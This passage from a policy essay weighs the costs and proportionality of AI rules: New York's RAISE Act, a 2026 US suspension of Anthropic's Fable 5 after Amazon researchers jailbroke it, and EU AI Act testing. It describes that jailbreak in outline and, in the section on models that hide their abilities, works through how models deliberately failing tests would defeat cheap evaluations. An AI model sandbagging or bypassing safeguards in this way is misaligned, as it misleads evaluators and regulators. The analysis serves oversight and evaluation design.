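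New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) describes changes introduced in January 2026 that bring the act closer to SB 53, including a revenue threshold and lower penalties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state oversight office. They must also file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As in California, legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors.

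New York charges large developers for the cost of the office that supervises them. The state has to calculate these fees, so part of the law's cost to developers is known. Developers still estimate for themselves how much staff time they spend on disclosure.

### Comparing the burden with developers' budgets

Supporters of SB 53 also pointed out that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training their most advanced models. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance programme would take 1% of that revenue. It is fair to compare spending on staff, paperwork and tests with a developer's revenue or training budget, because the developer pays for them itself. The comparison helps answer the claim that a rule would ruin developers, but it does not show that the money would be well spent.

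Those budgets are not a fair basis for judging the AI Act's effect on a company with one hiring product. A fixed cost of €400,000 might be trivial for a frontier developer but decisive for that company, which is why the scrutiny board repeatedly asked about small firms.

Developers' budgets also don't show the losses from delay, much of which fall on users. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that the EU's approach to technology has delayed product launches and discouraged investment. It is hard to work out how much regulation contributed. A company may launch late in Europe because of the AI Act, data protection law, a shortage of computing power or the need to support more languages. Attributing every late launch or avoided accident to the Act would overstate both its harms and its benefits.

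The economist Stephen Gibson and Winston Tang, both of the Harvard Kennedy School, accept that standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't fit AI rules well when the harms may be close to existential. They recommend caution, break-even analysis, and treating regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. California's SB 53 has some of this flexibility, because from 2027 the state's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions.

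### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

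The order's actual burden was much greater than its wording suggests. An analyst who expected only foreign users to lose access would have failed to count the American customers, all of whom lost it too.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

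David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the government could lift the control, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. When the government lifted it on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In these public statements, the officials explained what the government wanted but not why it needed to remove the model while Anthropic worked on a repair.

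Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more detailed account. The company's researchers tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model they tried, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, also called the response "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, and the company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

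US law did not require a proportionality test, but one is useful here. If Anthropic's results are right, the order fails or nearly fails on suitability, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed available. It also looks weak on necessity. The eventual remedy was an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The government could have set a short deadline for that fix, or asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work in the meantime and left the model available for everything else.

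The government's best defence is that on June 12 it didn't know whether the bypass had opened up all of Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic itself had warned in the spring that this ability was exceptional. If criminals had been able to use all of it for a few days, they might have done damage that no later order could undo, while the government could lift a suspension at any time. That could justify a suspension long enough to run the comparison with other models. It is a much weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, especially as the government had helped test its safeguards before release.

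Knowing how many people the suspension affected is not enough to work out how much harm it did. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but its older models remained available, so most users lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over their next choice. That advantage may have been almost nothing for someone drafting emails but substantial for a team repairing a hospital's software.

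It's odd that a disclosure law costing California less than $3 million a year came with an estimate of hourly courtroom costs, while the letter accompanying the order that took down a leading model gave no specifics. Emergencies explain some of this difference, but an authority that must act within hours can still publish its reasons a week later.

### Voluntary testing and approval

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes government vetting for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a basis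 in existing law or a new act of Congress.

Then, on June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It also warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The government agreed to a broad release by July 8, so the delay lasted about 12 days.

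Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary scheme amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) pointed to the threat implied by the action against Anthropic. A developer that has watched the government take down a competitor's model may not feel free to refuse a test. If release depends in practice on the government's approval, an assessment of costs should treat the scheme as licensing, even though it is called voluntary.

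The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Without the text, outsiders can't estimate how many releases the framework will delay, check whether the government treats similar models alike, or find out whether a less burdensome test would detect the same dangers.

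The Center for American Progress accepted that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Both object mainly to how the government used its power, and their objections wouldn't rule out a well-reasoned suspension.

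### From blocked requests to prevented harm

The June episode also produced some evidence about safeguards. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Before the release, Anthropic, government bodies and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's researchers still found a narrow jailbreak within days. Anthropic doesn't think any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

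The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but even a low rate could mean many of them. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a false alarm usually means a weaker answer instead of none.

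The episode is modest evidence in favour of testing. Researchers found a weakness, and the developer fixed it after learning of it. A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. A legal duty helps only if the developer would otherwise have skipped the test or ignored the result, and Anthropic had already built safeguards and let outsiders attack them without a licensing law.

There is no evidence yet on how well disclosure works. The first annual summary of incidents under SB 53 isn't due from California's emergency office until 2027. A rise in reports that year might mean that AI had become more dangerous or that developers had become more honest, so the state would need to know how many incidents went unreported before it could use the number of reports to judge the law. The EU's scrutiny board asked for indicators of success in 2020 for much the same reason.

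Blocking a request is also different from preventing an attack, because an attacker can use another model. One way to estimate the harm avoided is to multiply three fractions:

Share of harm avoided = share of attackers using the model × share the safeguard stops × share of those with no good alternative

Suppose a third of attackers would use the model, the safeguard stops 99% of them, and one in ten of those it stops has no good alternative. The safeguard then avoids about 3.3% of the harm. If stopping every attacker would save 600 units, this safeguard saves about 20, and a duty to install it that costs 10 units is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is at least about 33%.

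If the classifier stopped 99.9% of attackers instead of 99%, the saving would still be about 20 units. But if half of the attackers it stopped had no good alternative, the saving would rise to 99 units and the break-even probability would fall to about 9%. A government could get closer to that larger saving by applying the same duty to every developer whose model offers similar help. It would have more trouble with foreign models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was one of the models that found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

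## Proportionality of model testing under the EU AI Act

A regulator often can't say how much harm a safety test will prevent, but it may be able to say how much the test would reveal and what it would cost. Mougan and colleagues published a version of the proportionality test based on this idea in *Science* in February 2026. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but they wrote in a personal capacity. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the paper is a significant contribution by the office's staff but does not represent the office's views.

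### Who has to test, and how

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", which comes from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

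The Act doesn't specify the tests. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two levels of testing. Companies run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points such as a set amount of training or a new group of users. At least once before a model goes on the market, they also carry out a full assessment:

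1. They identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each.
2. They analyse each risk by testing the model, modelling how the harm would happen and estimating the risk.
3. They decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If the risks aren't acceptable, they add safeguards and start again.

The code invokes both proportionality and the precautionary principle, the latter particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

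In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to narrow the scope. Testing that is proportionate for the ten largest developers could be excessive for much smaller ones.

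The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after the summer's containment failures, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

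According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. With so few people, the office has its own reasons to ask which tests are worth the effort.

### The three steps applied to a test

For Mougan and colleagues, a test is suitable if it provides enough information about a particular risk. They propose four criteria:

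- **Realistic.** The test reflects real conditions, such as messy inputs and incomplete information.
- **Sensitive.** It can detect meaningful changes in what a model can do. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't do this.
- **Specific.** It measures something that matters for the risk, such as a skill that one step of an attack requires.
- **Rigorous.** It follows the science of measurement, so it measures what it should and gives consistent results.

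A test can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and regulators, advised by scientists, would decide case by case how much is enough.

Under the necessity step, a test is unnecessary if another one is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the test. It also includes intrusion, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt a service.

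At the balancing step, the regulator weighs what a test would reveal against its burden on the developer. If the burden is clearly too great, the regulator should choose an easier test, even though it reveals less. A more dangerous model justifies a more burdensome test. Where nobody has estimated the danger, the regulator can use early signs such as the training data, the number of likely users and whether anyone can download the model. The company's size also matters, as does whether it caused its own difficulties. For example, a developer that left only a week for testing before a launch would have a weak complaint about lack of time.

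Mougan and colleagues plot the tests by burden and effectiveness. Each method forms a curve, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer tasks, or with better or worse tools. The least burdensome tests at each level of effectiveness form a Pareto frontier. The scores below are invented for illustration, with 20 as the minimum for suitability.

| Test | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
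| Short screening test | 15 | 1 | Unsuitable |
| Long screening test | 40 | 5 | On the frontier |
| Short expert-style test | 40 | 12 | Unnecessary |
| Long expert-style test | 65 | 20 | On the frontier |
| Short realistic test | 60 | 35 | Unnecessary |
| Long realistic test | 85 | 60 | On the frontier |

The regulator can rule out the short expert-style test because the long screening test reveals as much with less than half the burden. It can also rule out the short realistic test because the long expert-style test is more informative and less burdensome. It has to choose among the remaining three tests by balancing.

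Necessity therefore rules out fewer options here than it did in the case of the puffed-rice sweets. The German court knew how much protection it wanted, so it could reject every measure more burdensome than a label. If a regulator had already decided that it needed 60 points of information, only the long expert-style test would remain. Without such a target, the regulator can use necessity to rule out wasteful tests, but not to decide whether a company should bear a burden of 5 or 60.

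Real tests also don't have a single information score. One may be more realistic and another more rigorous, so neither is at least as good as the other in every respect. The more qualities a regulator counts, the fewer tests it can reject as unnecessary. Mougan and colleagues accept that someone must then judge whether the remaining differences matter. If the differences are negligible, only the least burdensome test is necessary, so a company and a regulator could argue for a long time about whether they are negligible.

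### The cyberattack example

Mougan and colleagues compare three published methods, using the example of an attacker looking for flaws in open-source software. In all three, a model works on such tasks repeatedly in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval points the model to a planted flaw. It is the easiest and cheapest of the tests because it needs little setup and each run costs little.

BountyBench is closer to the work of professional security researchers. It covers more stages of an attack, so evaluators can see where a model gets stuck, but they have to set up several connected systems and pay for more computing power.

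Of the three, CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, and the model has to find and then exploit them under realistic conditions. The large number of cases makes the results statistically stronger. CyberGym also appears to be the most expensive.

All three methods are arguably suitable for this scenario, though none covers every kind of cyberattack, and codebreaking is missing from all of them. Mougan and colleagues find that each method has versions on the frontier, so none makes the others unnecessary. They suggest a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

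This order makes sense because a test with such strong hints is much better at clearing models than at convicting them. Suppose evaluators give the easy test to 1,000 models, of which 100 could carry out a real attack:

| Result of the easy test | Could carry out a real attack | Could not | Share that could |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model passes | 98 | 360 | 21% |
| Model fails | 2 | 540 | 0.4% |

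Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Failing the test lowers that chance to about 0.4%, while passing only doubles it. The evaluators can cheaply set aside the 542 models that fail and spend their money on the 458 that pass.

Tiered testing stops saving money once most models pass the first test. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the attack demonstration in Amazon's report on Fable 5. A test with planted flaws has therefore probably lost most of its value for screening the cyber skills of frontier models, and a regulator would have to use the expensive methods almost immediately. Tiered testing still limits the burden for weaker models, but it won't stop the cost of testing the strongest ones from rising.

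### Information before the risk has a number

Mougan and colleagues treat the benefit of a test as what it reveals about a risk. In most of the disputes over AI rules, the benefit is instead the harm a rule prevents, which depends on the unknown probability of that harm. A regulator can judge whether a cyber test resembles real attacks without knowing how many attacks there will be, so the proportionality test can begin before anyone has quantified the risk.

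Suppose that safeguards cost €10 million and would prevent a €1 billion loss if a model is dangerous. A regulator who compares expected costs should require the safeguards if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. If the regulator knows only that this probability is between 0.2% and 50%, this comparison can't determine whether to require them.

Suppose that a €1 million test would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is low, the regulator would otherwise require no safeguards, and the test would identify the rare dangerous model. If the probability is high, the regulator would otherwise require safeguards for every model, and the test would let harmless models go without them. The test is worth its cost at any probability between about 0.1% and 90%, which includes the regulator's whole range. The regulator can therefore justify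 the test even without knowing enough to justify the safeguards.

The range shrinks as the test gets more expensive. At €5 million, the test is worthwhile only between about 0.5% and 50%, and above €9.9 million it is never worthwhile. An unreliable test would shrink the range further. Mougan and colleagues have therefore considerably reduced the problem of the missing number, but they still need a rough idea of the danger, which is presumably why they bring the model's risk profile back in at the balancing step.

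The calculation also assumes that the regulator acts on the result, but none of the four criteria covers whether a test could change anyone's decision. A regulator using this framework should add that criterion, since a company can fairly object to paying for information that nobody will use.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how informative a test must be to count as suitable, how to establish that two tests are equally effective, or how to weigh information against burden. They want researchers who develop tests to publish comparisons of how informative and how burdensome they are. Even with good measurements, they say, the final balance requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". That is a fair description, but a company ordered to run an expensive test would want to know which part of the decision rested on science and which on judgment.

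### Models that hide their abilities

Inexpensive tests can clear a model only if failing a task shows that the model lacks the ability to do it. Failure does not show this if the model can do the task but deliberately does badly because it recognises that it is being tested.

In the invented example, 98 of the 100 dangerous models passed the easy test. If 10 of those 98 had failed on purpose, 12 of the 552 failing models would be dangerous, or about 2.2%, nearly six times the original figure. If half of the 98 had failed on purpose, the share would be 8.6%, close to the 10% the evaluators started with. The test would cost the same and look just as rigorous, but failing it would be almost no evidence that a model isn't dangerous. A regulator would need to know how often models hide their abilities, which is also unknown.

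A developer can cause a similar error without any deception by the model. The developer might allow few attempts, withhold useful tools or stop the test early, and then report that the model failed. Since the model's failure lets the developer avoid the expensive tests, the developer has little incentive to try harder to make the model succeed.

The code of practice deals with both problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use methods that minimise deception by the model and bring out its full abilities. These include giving it more computing time, better tools and extra training. Independent outside evaluators must normally examine the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they need, which can include the model's internal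 activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safety restrictions. A company is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The light tests at trigger points don't have to meet these standards. A full assessment before release gives evaluators another chance to find what the light tests missed, but a model can do damage before release, as the incident at Hugging Face showed.

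Safety margins help when tests miss some of a model's ability. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes them in its sample framework for companies. If a developer thinks its tests might miss a fifth of a model's ability, it could add safeguards once the model's test results reach 80% of the dangerous level. But a margin of that size wouldn't catch a capable model that deliberately scored close to zero.

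The possibility that a model is hiding its abilities also affects the necessity step. Under the code, companies may use less advanced methods that can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A model's failure on an easy test isn't conclusive if the model may have failed on purpose. A developer who objects that testing with access to the model's internals is unnecessary because HonestCyberEval is cheaper would then have to show that HonestCyberEval detects hidden abilities equally well.

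A cheap test can clear a model that fails a task if there is separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could, such as a similar failure after extra training on the same task. Without such evidence, a cheap test of a frontier model can help evaluators decide what to examine next, but they shouldn't stop examining the model because it failed the task.

### When has a company done enough?

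Mougan and colleagues would have testing continue until evaluators have "sufficient confidence" in their estimate of the risk. For a danger like loss of control, evaluators might never reach that confidence. Lawyers have had a similar argument about another part of the AI Act. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage the risks of those systems.

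The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable, because a company can always take one more precaution. The paper gave medical devices as an example. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let device manufacturers consider costs, and manufacturers then had to reduce risks regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that they were unsure how much risk reduction was enough, and some consultants advised clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document.

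Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, drawn from negligence law. What is reasonable depends on how likely and severe a harm is, what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour, for example, would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

Judging whether a precaution is reasonable still requires the missing probability of harm. One suggestion that partly deals with this is a rule from safety engineering, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may skip a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose that "grossly" means more than five times the expected benefit. The €10 million safeguards that would prevent a €1 billion loss would then be compulsory once the probability of that loss reached 0.2%,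 instead of 1%. The rule favours safety when the risk is uncertain, but someone has to choose the multiplier.

The final Act dropped the phrase "as far as possible" and instead requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as is "technically feasible". The remaining risk must be acceptable. Legislators did not adopt the explicit reasonableness threshold the European Parliament wanted, and scholars still disagree about whether companies may weigh costs. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, so companies have some time before they need an answer.

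Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the final text much as Fraser and Bello y Villarino had hoped. His three criteria are that providers should anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, take precautions unless the burden is grossly disproportionate, and keep up with the state of the art. As methods improve, a previously acceptable risk may become unacceptable.

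The last criterion is sensible when a fault has a known remedy, but less reassuring when no remedy exists. Teichmann suggests that a provider might defend a remaining risk by arguing that nobody yet knows how to remove it. A company could then use the best available safeguards and still have a dangerous model, as with jailbreaks. Teichmann also writes that a system should stay off the market if the best methods can't make its risk acceptable. That condition has to come first for frontier AI, because otherwise the least understood dangers would be the easiest to excuse.

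### Is the Act really risk-based?

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the industry group CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) argues that the problem starts with how the Act sorts AI into categories. He says legislators chose the categories with little evidence and ignored the benefits of AI. For example, a tool for finding duplicate records can count as high-risk merely because of the sector that uses it, unless its provider shows otherwise.

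He also objects that a sliding scale of risk doesn't fit fundamental rights, because an act is either lawful or unlawful. The final verdict is binary, but courts reach it by grading how seriously a measure interferes with a right, as the German court did with the two insults in *Titanic*.

He criticizes the rules for general-purpose models more strongly. He points out that providers get little guidance on what a systemic risk is, and that nobody can quantify such risks in the way the Act's definition of risk seems to require. He also rejects the computing threshold, because danger depends on the quality of the data, the design of the model and its use, and models with less training can be just as risky. In his account, France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

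The emphasis on information partly answers Ebers's objection, since a duty to investigate a risk doesn't require anyone to have quantified it already. The computing threshold is harder to defend. It is a simple screening test that regulators can apply without running the model, and exceeding it is only a weak sign of danger. But a good screening test has to be reliable when it clears a model, and this one isn't if Ebers is right that smaller models can be equally dangerous. The Act would then require expensive tests of some harmless large models but not of dangerous small ones. The experts who drafted the code suggested considering thresholds based partly on capability, which would help, though someone would have to test a model to find out whether it crossed one.

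### Who sets the standard?

EU courts let political institutions choose the level of protection. Under the code of practice, the developer initially makes much of that choice by writing its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it gives the AI Office access to them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. This makes it harder to relax the standard just before a profitable launch, but a company can still choose a lenient one at the start.

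Fraser and Bello y Villarino had the same concern about high-risk systems. They feared that "state of the art" would come to mean whatever large technology companies did. They noted that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted as it competed with OpenAI. They wanted regulators to guide these judgments, with input from the people the systems affect.

The AI Office could begin by publishing the minimum information it expects about each major risk, with examples of tests that provide it. A developer that wanted to use a cheaper test would then have to show that it provides the same information. If the AI Office still demanded a more expensive test, it would have to explain what the cheaper one had missed.
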